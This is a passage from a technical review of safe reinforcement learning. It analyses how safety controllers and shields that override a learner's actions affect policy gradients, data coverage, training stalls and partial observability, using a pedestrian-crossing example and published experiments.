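This matters most for algorithms such as TD3, which trains a critic to estimate the value of each action and then moves the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. SAC does much the same with sampled actions. On the flat part of the curve, no direction raises the estimate. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor held at one state. They trained a critic on random actions, then took 50 steps toward higher estimated value from an unsafe starting proposal. Without a controller, the proposal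 reached the best action, which was also safe. With a projecting controller, the proposal never entered the safe set, and even its projection missed the best action.

In PPO and A2C, the critic estimates only the value of a state, so these methods don't improve the policy by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action. Equal advantages therefore affect them less. The update can't rank aliased proposals against each other, but it can still rank the whole group against all other proposals. In the crossing with a "creep" option, for example, "go" and "wait" both earned 0.3, and their expected updates were −0.008 and −0.001. This eight-to-one ratio comes from their probabilities, 0.8 and 0.1, and doesn't depend on which of them is dangerous.

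Overridden steps still carry little information when the controller is treated as part of the policy instead of the environment. For A2C, the two treatments give identical updates, and in experiments by Markgraf and colleagues their results matched to the last printed digit. For deterministic policies such as TD3's, the update does change, but the derivative of the projection is zero in directions where changing the proposed action does not change the executed one.

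The lemma assumes a perfect critic, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that an imperfect one may reduce the problem. A neural network trained on a finite sample tends to extend the slope of the curve somewhat past 12 degrees, and that accidental slope can lead proposals back towards the safe set. Their results partly fit this idea. On the pendulum, a trained TD3 policy needed 0.01 corrections per test episode, against about 170 for A2C. On the quadrotor, TD3 needed 194 and A2C needed 200, so if critic error helped TD3 on the pendulum, it helped little here. The two algorithms also differ in too many other respects for the comparison to isolate the critic's effect.

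### How much data an override costs

A simple calculation shows roughly how much information is lost. Suppose PPO collects a batch of 2,048 steps and the controller overrides 70 percent of them, so the vehicle takes the learner's proposed action on about 614. Assume that each of those 614 steps contributes an average signal $g$ to the gradient, that each overridden step contributes zero on average, and that every step adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

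Without overrides, the average over $N$ steps has a signal-to-noise ratio of $g\sqrt{N}/\sigma$. If the overridden steps stay in the average, they reduce the signal to $0.3g$ without changing the noise, so the ratio drops to 0.3 times its original value. Because the ratio grows with the square root of $N$, restoring it takes $1/0.3^2 \approx 11$ times as many steps, or about 22,800 instead of 2,048. If the program instead drops the overridden steps from the policy update, the average covers only $0.3N$ steps, but the signal stays at $g$. The ratio is then $g\sqrt{0.3N}/\sigma$, and restoring it takes $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ times as many steps, or about 6,800.

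| Share of steps overridden | Data needed if overridden steps stay in | Data needed if they are dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 11 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |

Overrides increase the amount of data a learner needs, negligibly if they are rare and severely if they are constant. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, the controller still overrode PPO policies trained with projection on the quadrotor at 46 to 47 percent of steps, which corresponds to needing about 3.5 times as much data. This factor shrinks as the learner gets better at staying within the limits, because it triggers the controller less often.

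The calculation treats each step as an isolated decision, so it underestimates what the learner can learn from a longer episode. Suppose the vehicle approaches the crossing too fast and the controller brakes for the next five steps. The learner chose the approach speed freely, and the lower rewards during braking enter the advantage estimate for that choice. With the common settings of 0.99 for the discount and 0.95 for the estimator's decay, a residual five steps later still has 74 percent of its weight. The overridden steps therefore carry little information about the proposals made during the takeover, but they are informative about the action that led to it. A program that drops overridden steps should remove only their terms in the policy update and keep their rewards. If it deletes the transitions, the advantage estimate for a fast approach no longer includes the lower rewards that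 followed.

Assuming that the steps are independent causes an error in the other direction. If each takeover lasts 50 steps, the 1,434 overridden steps come from only about 29 takeovers, so the batch has about 29 examples of what leads to one. The assumption of equal noise is also doubtful, because a failsafe controller that always brakes may produce very regular outcomes, while a random backup produces erratic ones.

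### What an overridden step still shows

The assumption that overridden steps contribute nothing is also too strong within a single step. The simplest override of all makes this easy to see. A motor has a maximum torque, the policy draws from a normal distribution that has no maximum, and the simulator clips whatever exceeds the limit. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, analysed what such samples contribute. For a proposal $u$ and an upper limit $\beta$, their result amounts to

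$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}_{u \ge \beta}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid s)\right] = \nabla_\theta \Pr(u \ge \beta \mid s),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{u \ge \beta}$ is 1 for clipped proposals and 0 for the rest. On average, clipped samples affect the policy only through the total probability of being clipped. If being clipped leads to worse returns than staying inside the limit, the gradient lowers that probability. The differences among clipped proposals add noise and nothing else.

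In the steering example, suppose the learner draws angles from a normal distribution with a mean of 13.05 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, so that 70 percent of proposals exceed the 12-degree limit. Suppose also that each degree of executed steering reduces the reward by 1. Without the controller, lowering the mean by one degree would raise the expected reward by 1. With the controller, a small change in the mean changes only 30 percent of the executed angles, so the slope of the expected reward is 0.3 per degree. This agrees with the dilution in the rough calculation. However, the overridden steps supply 22 percent of that remaining slope, because their reward is below average and the update pushes the policy away from them.

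The noise is visible in individual samples. The factor that multiplies the advantage, $\nabla \log \pi$ with respect to the mean, is −0.14 for a proposal of 12.5 degrees and +0.74 for one of 16 degrees. Both proposals led to 12 degrees, yet the standard update moves the mean in opposite directions for the two, about five times as strongly for the second. Fujita and Maeda replace the factor for each clipped proposal with the average over all clipped proposals, which is 0.25 here. They prove that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged and never increases the variance of the gradient estimate. In simulated robot-control tasks, the modified update generally learned better than the standard one.

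If random variation in later rewards dominates the noise, the steering example gives these costs relative to learning without a controller:

| Treatment of overridden steps | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Standard update | 11 times |
| Group average in place of individual factors | 7.3 times |
| Dropped from the policy update | 8.8 times |

Dropping the overridden steps loses far more than the 3.3 in the rough calculation, because an allowed proposal is informative partly by comparison with overridden ones. The choice of baseline also starts to matter when the average no longer includes all proposals. If the critic also trains only on the allowed steps, the slope falls from 0.3 to 0.08, because each allowed proposal is then compared only with other allowed proposals. Keeping the overridden steps and treating them as a group is better where the program can do it.

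*Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) extends the argument from clipping to any fixed map that sends several proposals to one executed action. Its main example is a video game in which the policy draws a two-dimensional vector and the game uses only its direction. The vector's length has no effect on play, but the standard update still depends on it. The paper shows that replacing the log-probability of the proposal with the log-probability that the policy and the map together produce the executed action lowers the variance of the gradient estimate without introducing bias. This result qualifies the case against logging executed actions, since they are better to log than proposals if the program scores them with the probability that they would be carried out.

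The learner can seldom calculate the probability of the executed action when a safety controller can override it. A steering limit is an exception, because the probability takes only one evaluation of the normal cumulative distribution function. The limit can even vary with the state, as long as the learner knows it. When the controller projects actions onto a safe set of several dimensions, there is generally no formula for the probability. When the controller is a human supervisor or responds to a hazard the learner cannot observe, the learner doesn't know how proposed actions are mapped to executed ones. In these cases, it has to use the noisy standard update.

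### States that never enter the data

A run with the controller and a run without it are identical until the learner first proposes an unsafe action. When the controller overrides that action, the learner doesn't observe its outcome, which might have been a collision, a near miss or a recovery. The learner also misses the states its own policy would have visited afterwards, and instead collects data from the states the controller steers it into. If the failsafe response is to brake, a learner that often triggers it may spend most of its batch standing still beside an obstacle and rarely practise driving past one.

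How much this matters depends on whether the controller stays on after training. If it does, the policy will never need data from the missing states, since the on-policy data come from exactly the situations it will face. If someone removes the controller, the policy will enter states it was not trained on.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured this with simulated robots that cross a 10-metre arena to goals on the far side. During training, a central controller projected the robots' joint action onto the safe set, so no collisions occurred. In the final test, without the controller, policies trained with SAC reached every goal but collided in 98.3 percent of episodes with three robots and four obstacles.

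They attribute this to aliasing, which lets SAC overvalue unsafe proposals whose consequences the controller had corrected. The estimates are too high only for an environment without the controller. In the filtered environment they were correct, because the controller prevented the unsafe consequences and heading straight for the goal earned a full reward. The policy resembles the one that always proposes "go" at the crossing, which performs flawlessly only while the controller is on.

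A comparison with another off-policy method partly separates the two losses. Implicit Q-learning learns only from executed actions and never evaluates its critic on actions absent from the data, so it avoids errors from aliasing. Trained with the same controller, it collided in 8.0 percent of episodes. Aliased values therefore explain much of the gap, but some collisions remain even though the method imitated only safe actions. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute these to poor coverage. The data contain no near-collisions, so a policy that drifts slightly closer to an obstacle than the controller would have allowed reaches states it was not trained on. When they tested the same policies with 16 robots, where crowding makes near-collisions common, both methods collided in every episode.

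Adding synthetic near-collision states, labelled with the controller's responses, reduced collisions with three robots to zero for both implicit Q-learning and SAC. However, these states fill the gap in coverage and also train the policy directly on safe actions, so the result doesn't show how much of SAC's failure came from each cause. Neither algorithm is on-policy, and the experiment did not include PPO.

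In the same paper, Gadipudi and colleagues measure coverage by a constant $C$ such that the deployed policy visits no region of states more than $C$ times as often as the training distribution samples it. If near-collisions make up 5 percent of the states in deployment and 0.1 percent of those in training, $C$ is at least 50. The bound they prove on the probability of a collision grows in proportion to $C$. If the deployed policy visits a region that the controller kept out of the training data entirely, no finite $C$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

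### How a run can stall

More data or a permanent controller might make up for slow learning and missing states, but a stall is worse because the learner stops improving. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026) observed a stall and examined the critic. Their controller uses a model learned from data to predict the next state, and projects each proposed action onto the set of actions predicted to keep the system within its limits. They trained SAC on two versions of CartPole, a task in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright, with five random seeds per version. The cart had to hold a fixed position in one version and follow a moving target in the other.

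Without a takeover penalty, 4 of the 10 runs never learned. Those four had returns of 8 to 32, while the other six reached about 136. In one of the four, the controller mapped 55 percent of the range of possible proposals to a single executed action. The critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range of proposals, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned.

The stall sustains itself. Early in training, most proposals have the same outcome, so the critic learns that the choice of action makes no difference. It then gives the policy no gradient to follow, and the policy keeps making the same kinds of proposals, which produce more aliased data and reinforce the critic's estimate. SAC's replay buffer doesn't help if aliasing dominates from the start, because the old data are aliased too.

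Critic error can reduce the problem by extending a useful slope into the aliased region, but it can also extend the flatness to actions outside that region. In this result, the estimate was flat over the whole range, although only 55 percent of it was aliased. The other 45 percent may have had nearly equal values too, or the critic may have extended the flat part to actions whose outcomes differed.

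Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron then added a takeover penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, so the reward depends on the proposal even when the controller overrides it. None of the 10 runs stalled, and the four that had stalled without the penalty reached returns between 134 and 137. In a third arrangement, they kept the penalty but trained the critic on executed actions, while still using it to evaluate the policy's proposals. One run in 10 stalled, with a return of 31. Such a critic has no training data for unsafe proposals, so its estimates for them can be arbitrary.

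| SAC on CartPole | Stalled runs |
|---|---|
| Critic trained on proposed actions, no takeover penalty | 4 of 10 |
| Critic trained on proposed actions, with takeover penalty | 0 of 10 |
| Critic trained on executed actions, with takeover penalty | 1 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few for the difference between none and one to show reliably which actions the critic should train on. Even the drop from four to none gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09 in Fisher's exact test, so the evidence for the penalty comes as much from measurements of the critic as from the count.

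PPO did not stall in this study. With the same controller and no such penalty in its reward, it averaged returns of 136 and 138 on the two versions of the task, with almost no spread between seeds. One plausible reason is that PPO doesn't need a slope in the critic. It can learn from the difference in reward between allowed and overridden proposals, as long as the initial policy is broad enough to make some proposals that the controller allows.

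That protection disappears once the policy's mean is well inside the aliased region. If the steering policy has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the 12-degree limit is four standard deviations below the mean. The controller then allows about one proposal in 31,600, or one every 15 batches of 2,048 steps. In the other batches, the controller changes every proposal to 12 degrees, and the updates consist of noise. Unlike SAC, PPO has no replay buffer, so it can't keep the rare allowed proposal for later updates.

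The CartPole study contains a hint of this. Its PPO used a Beta distribution, which only produces actions within the motor's range. When Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron substituted a normal distribution with clipping, the average return on the fixed-position version fell from 136 to 58, and one of the five seeds broke a safety limit in every test episode. They explain that the mean of a normal policy can drift outside the range, where clipping hides any further movement. On the moving-target version, the same substitution lowered the return by only three points, so the drift does not always happen.

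## What changes when the learner cannot see the constraint

In the examples so far, the learner could see whatever made the controller step in, so it could learn one preference for visits when a pedestrian is crossing and another for visits when the road is clear. When the parked van blocks its camera, the learner gets the same image on both kinds of visit and has to use the same action probabilities for both. The controller still overrides "go" on some visits and allows it on others.

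### Overrides that look like chance

The usual model for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) defines it as an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of observations and a probability $O(z \mid s)$ of receiving observation $z$ in state $s$. The learner receives $z$ but not $s$. The most it can infer about the state is a belief $b$, which gives the probability $b(s)$ of each state $s$ based on its past observations and actions.

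The controller's map $f(s,a)$ still uses the true state. For a learner with belief $b$ that proposes $a$, the executed action is therefore random:

$$\Pr(a' \text{ is executed} \mid b, a) = \sum_{s:\, f(s,a) = a'} b(s).$$

If a pedestrian is present on 20 percent of visits, choosing "go" results in going with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.2. The controller follows a fixed rule, but a supervisor who vetoed one "go" in five at random would produce the same records.

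Crediting the proposed action still gives an unbiased gradient, because the gradient is now averaged over whether a hidden pedestrian is present as well as over the learner's proposals, but individual samples are noisier. Suppose the learner proposes "go" half the time. On a road that is always clear, every sample pushes the logit of "go" up by 0.175. With the hidden pedestrian, the average reward is 0.58. An unimpeded "go" then pushes the logit up by 0.21, a "wait" pushes it up by 0.14, and an overridden "go" pushes it down by 0.14. The average push is still correct, at 0.14 upwards, but one "go" in five is overridden and moves the policy in the wrong direction.

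This matters more when the two actions have similar average rewards. If a pedestrian is present 20 percent of the time, "go" earns 0.56 more than "wait" on average, and the reward for "go" has a standard deviation of 0.28, so a handful of visits is enough to show which is better. If a pedestrian were present 90 percent of the time, the difference would shrink to 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The learner would then need to propose "go" about 36 times before the difference reached two standard errors.

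Longer episodes can add an error that more data does not remove. PPO's critic estimates one value per input. If the input is a single camera image, and the likely state behind that image depends on how the vehicle got there, the critic averages over histories with different expected returns. The error carries over into PPO's advantage estimates. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, avoids it by using the whole return of the episode, but its gradient estimates are noisier.

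### A pedestrian on one visit in five

With the controller on, proposing "go" has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, and proposing "wait" has an expected reward of 0.3, so the learner comes to propose "go" every time. Not seeing the pedestrian doesn't reduce its average reward, since a learner that could see the pedestrian would also average 0.86.

Hiding the constraint changes what the learner prefers. When the learner could see the pedestrian, it was indifferent between "go" and "wait" on the dangerous visits. When the van hides the pedestrian, the learner strictly prefers "go" on every visit, including the dangerous ones.

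A takeover penalty $\lambda$ lowers the value of "go" to $0.86 - 0.2\lambda$. This falls below 0.3, the value of waiting, only when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.8, nearly three times the reward for crossing. Above that level the learner waits on every visit, including the four in five when the road is clear, and loses an average of 0.56 per visit. No penalty makes it wait only for pedestrians, because it cannot tell the visits apart.

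The result is very different when the learner sees the full state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) analyses a setting in which an intervention ends the learner's episode. If the controller always leaves at least one action alone, any negative reward for an intervention, however small, makes every optimal policy avoid interventions altogether. The same happens in the pedestrian example if the learner can see the pedestrian. When a pedestrian is present, a penalty of 0.01 makes "go" worth 0.29 against 0.3 for "wait", and the penalty has no effect when the road is clear.

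Now suppose someone removes the controller and a collision has a reward of −100. "Go" is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.2, and "wait" is still worth 0.3. The learner had no reason to expect this, because its training data contained no collisions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* states that if a supervisor overrides the learner in training but not in deployment, the policy should not learn to rely on the overrides. At this crossing, a reward-maximizing learner relies on them completely. For "go" to be worth as little in training as it is without the controller, the takeover penalty would have to be 100.3, which is the 100 lost in a collision plus the 0.3 that the vehicle earns when the controller makes it wait.

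### Takeovers as observations

A takeover also gives the learner information about what it cannot see. If the controller has just changed "go" to "wait", someone is behind the van and may still be there a moment later. A policy with memory can use this information, with or without an explicit override flag.

Let $q$ be the chance of a pedestrian given what the learner remembers. "Go" is then worth $1 - 0.7q - \lambda q$, and the learner prefers to wait when

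$$\lambda > \frac{0.7\,(1-q)}{q}.$$

| Chance of a pedestrian | Worth of "go" without a penalty | Penalty above which the learner waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.965 | 13.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the vehicle gets a second and last decision at the same crossing, and a takeover on the first raises the chance of a pedestrian to 0.9. A penalty of 0.1 makes "go" worth 0.37 − 0.09 = 0.28, so the learner waits. If there was no takeover, the chance is at most 0.2, "go" is worth at least 0.84, and the learner goes. Memory has cut the necessary penalty from 2.8 to less than 0.1, and the learner no longer waits at clear crossings. Without a penalty, it would propose "go" even at a chance of 0.9.

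Remembering takeovers helps only after the learner has triggered one. In a longer episode, the learner must also propose "go" to find out whether the pedestrian has left, because the controller never overrides "wait". It may therefore accept a small penalty for the information. The more serious problem comes when someone removes the controller. A policy that learned to wait after a takeover then never experiences one, so it drives into the pedestrian the first time it proposes "go".

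Other sources of history do not have this weakness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) studied constraints that depend on the path taken so far. Low and Kumar trained a recurrent network on trajectories labelled safe or unsafe and gave its running summary to a version of SAC. A policy that received only the current state could not fully meet the constraint. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a window of recent observations and actions to predict the near-term risk of each possible action. One task was simulated insulin dosing, where the same glucose reading can be safe or dangerous because meals go unrecorded and insulin acts slowly. Virtual adults spent 82.0 percent of the time in the target range, and the method took about a tenth of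 the computing time of a planner that maintains a full belief. Both studies support the use of memory, but neither tested it with an outside controller that overrides the learner.

Another approach is to give the policy the same information as the controller. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose friction or gravity changes from one episode to the next. The system compresses recent transitions into a few numbers that describe the current dynamics. The policy receives these numbers as extra inputs, and the shield uses them to predict which actions are dangerous. During training, a safety term in the objective steers the policy away from unsafe regions, and during execution the shield filters its actions. This works for friction because friction affects every movement the robot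 makes, whereas a pedestrian behind a van doesn't affect the transitions until the controller reacts.

### Shielding under partial observability

Carr and colleagues ran the fullest test of shields in POMDPs. They tested two on-policy learners, PPO and REINFORCE, alongside two versions of deep Q-learning and a discrete SAC. The six environments are small grid worlds. In one, a rover with noisy position and battery readings must reach the far corner without running out of energy. In another, a robot crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each step will carry it. In the other four, the agent must evade, avoid or intercept moving robots that are only partly visible, or collect rocks that may be dangerous.

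The shield does not observe the true state in any of them. It is given the possible transitions, but not their probabilities, and the same history of observations and actions as the learner. It uses these to compute the set of states the system might be in. It then masks any action that could lead outside the region from which a policy can still avoid all bad states and be certain to reach the goal eventually.

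Unlike in the roadside sensor case, a learner with perfect memory and the same map could predict every decision the shield makes, so the constraint is hidden only from a learner that acts on the latest observation alone. The shield also masks actions instead of overriding them, so the experiments leave out the noise that random-looking overrides add to the learner's data.

Under these conditions the shield mostly sped up learning. Rewards were rare, and a learner that kept crashing seldom reached one. In the maze, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps, while a random policy with the shield reached the goal after about 47. Without help from the map, a learner in the avoidance task settled in a corner and earned −100, whereas the best policy earns 991. Carr and colleagues also gave the learner the set of possible states as an extra input, which helped less than the shield. When they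 made the environments fully observable, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six, even without the shield, so missing information accounted for much of the difficulty.

The shield did not always help. In the evasion task, its blocking was seldom useful and made little difference. In the rover task with very short episodes, unshielded learners did better because they headed for the goal at the risk of running out of battery, whereas the shield sent the rover back to recharge. Deep Q-learning had difficulty finding the best policy even with a shield.

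Carr and colleagues then removed the shield partway through training. In one version they switched it off all at once after 1,000 episodes. In the other they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so that the learner began to experience the consequences of unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most of them. The violation counts below are for REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six environments, with at most one violation per episode.

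| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch-off, the learner violated the constraint in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes, compared with 63 percent for the learner that never had a shield. Gradual withdrawal led to only 27 violations, but that number is low partly because the shield was still working some of the time. The 5 violations after learning are better evidence that the policy had learned the shield's restrictions.

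These results are encouraging about removing the shield, but in the runs for which Carr and colleagues plot the returns after removal, the learner kept the set of possible states as an input, so it could still recognize the situations in which the shield used to act. The vehicle behind the van has no such input, and gradual withdrawal would have to let it hit some pedestrians before it learned that going is dangerous.

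A shield that considers every possible state also becomes very cautious when observations are poor. With only the vehicle's camera, it could never rule out a pedestrian, so it would mask "go" on every visit and the vehicle would always earn 0.3. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) raises this objection to the design by Carr and colleagues. Its own shield uses labelled data to estimate how often the perception system errs. It allows an action only if the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability under every belief consistent with those estimates. With a known 20 percent chance of a pedestrian, such a shield would allow "go" at a required probability of 0.8 and block it at 0.9. This method needs more computation, and the version with a formal guarantee does not scale to the paper's largest models. The paper tests how shields perform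 at runtime but does not study how they affect learning.

Computation also limits the original design, since the number of sets of possible states grows exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* splits the environment into overlapping regions, computes a small shield for each, and allows an action only if every relevant shield allows it. This cut the computation from 6,314 seconds to 1,504 for a maze with 257 states, and from 1,510 seconds to 213 for an evasion task with 10,368 states. It also produced shields for several larger tasks on which the single-shield method ran out of time. The paper reports a gain in scale of two orders of magnitude, but the largest task with a stated size has 49,235 states, only about five times as many as the largest that a single shield handled.

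Learners with the combined shields had no violations. During training, they reached the goal in 75 percent of runs, compared with 90 percent for learners with a single shield and 25 percent for learners with none. After training, learners with either kind of shield reached the goal in 95 percent of runs, and those without one did so in 40 percent. The violation counts for unshielded learners are identical to those from 2022, although the newer study covers four kinds of environment instead of six, so they are probably not an independent replication. The study did not test what happens when the shields are removed.

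### Hidden information for training only

Engineers often have more information during training than the finished system will have, especially in simulation. Researchers call this extra information privileged information. The simplest way to use it is to give it to the critic, because PPO and A2C need the critic only during training.

At the crossing, a critic that sees the pedestrian can give two estimates instead of one. If the learner proposes each action half the time, these are 0.65 for a clear road and 0.3 with a pedestrian. An overridden "go" then earns exactly its estimate of 0.3, so it contributes nothing to the update, whereas with the ordinary critic it pushed the policy in the wrong direction. The variance of the push falls by half, but its average is still 0.14 because the policy chooses its proposals without regard to the pedestrian. The learner still ends up proposing "go"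 every time, since a better critic reduces the noise from overrides without changing which proposal earns more.

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses privileged information much more widely. Its learner controls simulated robots from small camera images. It learns a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will develop after each action, and practises on sequences that the model generates. During training, a second world model, the critics and the networks that predict rewards and safety costs all receive the simulator's true state. Training also pulls the camera-based model's internal state towards a version informed by this privileged information. Only the camera-based model and the policy run after training.

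On five navigation tasks, with three runs each, this learner earned more reward than SafeDreamer, a similar method without privileged information, and kept safety costs near zero. On a second benchmark, Huang and colleagues report a 136 percent improvement in performance, with 28 percent more training time than SafeDreamer. Most of the benefit disappeared when they removed the step that aligns the internal states, which suggests that a privileged critic contributes little by itself in these tasks. Two rival methods for using privileged information did worse than SafeDreamer on the second benchmark, and copying a teacher policy that sees the true state did much worse. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden information did not help in every task. The algorithm kept the policy safe by penalizing expected safety costs, and no controller intervened in training, so the study does not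 measure how much a privileged critic helps when a controller overrides the learner.

They support the design with a theorem that the best value computed from true states is never lower than the best value computed from observations. This is weaker support than it sounds, because any extra value comes from acting on information that the deployed policy does not have. In the crossing example, with no controller and a collision penalty of 100, a driver who sees the pedestrian can earn 0.86 on average, while one whose view is blocked by the van can earn at most 0.3.

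Copying a better-informed teacher fails for a related reason. Suppose the teacher drives at 10 metres per second when the road is clear, but on one visit in five it stops for a pedestrian that the student cannot see. A student trained to minimize its squared error will learn to drive at the average, 8 metres per second, on every visit. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by withholding information from the teacher. The teacher is a safety filter with access to a simulator's exact positions, and the student is a filter that receives three recent camera frames, the robot's speed and the proposed action. The teacher takes a person into account only if they appeared in at least one of those frames. It estimates the person's current position from where they were last visible, and adds a margin in case they have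 changed speed or direction.

The student learned by imitation, so this was not a test of reinforcement learning under overrides. Still, the same principle could make a controller's decisions predictable to an on-policy learner. Any resulting accidents would be virtual in simulation, but on a real road the controller would have to ignore a pedestrian that the roadside sensor had detected.

### Whether a world model represents the hazard

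Memory and world models can only help if the learner's observations contain some trace of the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this on a robot arm with two kinds of hidden hazard in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C, but an ordinary camera barely reveals the wax's temperature. In the other, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. Camera images showed any spill but not whether the bottle held rice beforehand.

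The wax experiment compared safety filters trained inside two world models. The filter with both ordinary and thermal images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter with only ordinary images failed to lift it in 17 of 20. A third world model received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the thermal ones during training. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera, but it acted earlier than the filter with thermal input and at more variable temperatures. The extra training had taught it to lift the pan to deal with overheating, but ordinary images still contained too little information to show when to lift it.

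In the rice task, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues then chose a stricter intervention threshold for each model, based on recorded spills. Both systems then spilled in 14 percent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the system with touch allowed 60 percent of harmless pours and the camera-only system 18 percent. The stricter threshold made up for the missing touch information only by blocking many safe actions, much as the large takeover penalty made the vehicle wait at clear crossings. In both tasks, the filters acted on finished controllers, and no learner trained under their interventions.

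### Telling the learner about an override

The crossing example suggests that an override flag could help a policy with memory. But we know of no experiment that trains the same learner under the same controller with and without such a flag.

The nearest comparison is in the maze experiments by Carr and colleagues. They gave an unshielded learner the observation, the set of possible states and the list of actions that the shield would have allowed. It did far worse than a shielded learner that received only the observation, so the extra information did not make up for the lack of enforcement. This does not settle whether a flag would help, because the learner receives the list before it acts but would receive a flag only after the controller has replaced an action. The two learners also differed in both enforcement and information.

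A direct test would need a hazard that lasts several steps, because a flag can help only with later choices. It would also need runs without the controller, because a policy that has learned to wait for a flag will never receive one in those runs.

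## How the moment of takeover changes the data

Two safety controllers can prevent the same collision but leave the learner with very different data if one brakes early and the other brakes at the last safe moment. A controller's designers choose when it steps in, how long it keeps control, and in what state it hands control back. Experiments often change several of these at once, so it helps to separate them first in a constructed example.

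### A side road at step 7

A vehicle drives at 10 metres per second, each time step lasts one second, and an obstacle blocks the road at step 10. A side road at step 7 leads around the obstacle. The learner turns into it with probability 0.1 and otherwise drives on. The reward is 1 for getting past the obstacle and 0.3 for stopping in front of it.

If the controller takes over at step 5 and brakes gently to a halt, the vehicle rolls past the junction while the controller is in charge, so the learner never tries the side road. More training doesn't help, because the batch never contains a choice the learner made at the junction.

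If the controller waits until step 9, the learner tries the side road about once in ten episodes. A batch of 2,048 steps holds about 200 episodes of ten steps, so about 20 of them include the side road. The average return is 0.37, which gives turning an advantage of 0.63 and driving on an advantage of −0.07. With a single logit for turning, the expected update is

$$0.1 \times 0.63 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times (-0.07) \times (-0.1) = 0.063,$$

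so the learner comes to turn more and more often.

Most controllers act on an estimate of risk rather than a step count. Suppose the estimated risk doubles at every step and reaches 1 at the obstacle. The estimate is 0.031 at step 5 and 0.5 at step 9, so a takeover threshold of 0.03 produces the early takeover and a threshold of 0.4 produces the late one. If the estimates are noisy, the result falls between these two cases. If the controller takes over by step 5 in 95 percent of episodes, the learner tries the side road in 0.5 percent of all episodes, or about once per batch.

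An early takeover keeps the learner off the side road only if the controller is still in charge at the junction. If the controller takes over at step 5, slows the vehicle a little and hands back control at step 6, the learner reaches the junction in charge and turns one time in ten, as before. The state at handback also matters. If the controller hands back control after stopping just short of the obstacle, the vehicle has already passed the junction. If it first reverses to a point before the junction, the learner gets a second attempt in the same episode, and its chance of trying the side road rises from 10 to 19 percent.

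### The case for stepping in early

From step 5, the vehicle has 50 metres to stop and must brake at 1 m/s². From step 9, it has 10 metres and must brake at 5 m/s², which is an emergency stop. If the controller reacts half a second late, the early takeover requires 1.1 m/s² and the late one requires 10 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. On a wet road where the tyres can provide only 4 m/s², the late takeover fails even if the controller reacts instantly.

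Abrupt corrections may also make learning harder. The vehicle does what the learner chose until it reaches the trigger, then brakes hard, so a small change in position causes a large change in what follows. The critic has to fit that jump, and its errors there enter the advantage estimates for the learner's last actions before the takeover. Gradually blending the learner's command with the controller's would make the change less abrupt.

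Late takeover can also concentrate the data at the boundary. If the controller stops the vehicle in front of the obstacle and immediately hands back control, a learner that keeps proposing to drive forward spends about 40 steps of a 50-step episode on the same few metres of road.

The arguments about abruptness and crowding are based only on reasoning. A study that trained a policy with PPO provides some experimental evidence on room for error.

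### Taking over when an action adds risk

Wagener, Boots and Cheng introduced a method called SAILR in 2021, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. SAILR bases the takeover on how much risk the learner's action adds. Let $\mu$ be the backup policy, and let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, discounted for delay, if the vehicle executes $a$ now and the backup chooses every later action. $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the same probability if the backup takes over immediately. The controller steps in when

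$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

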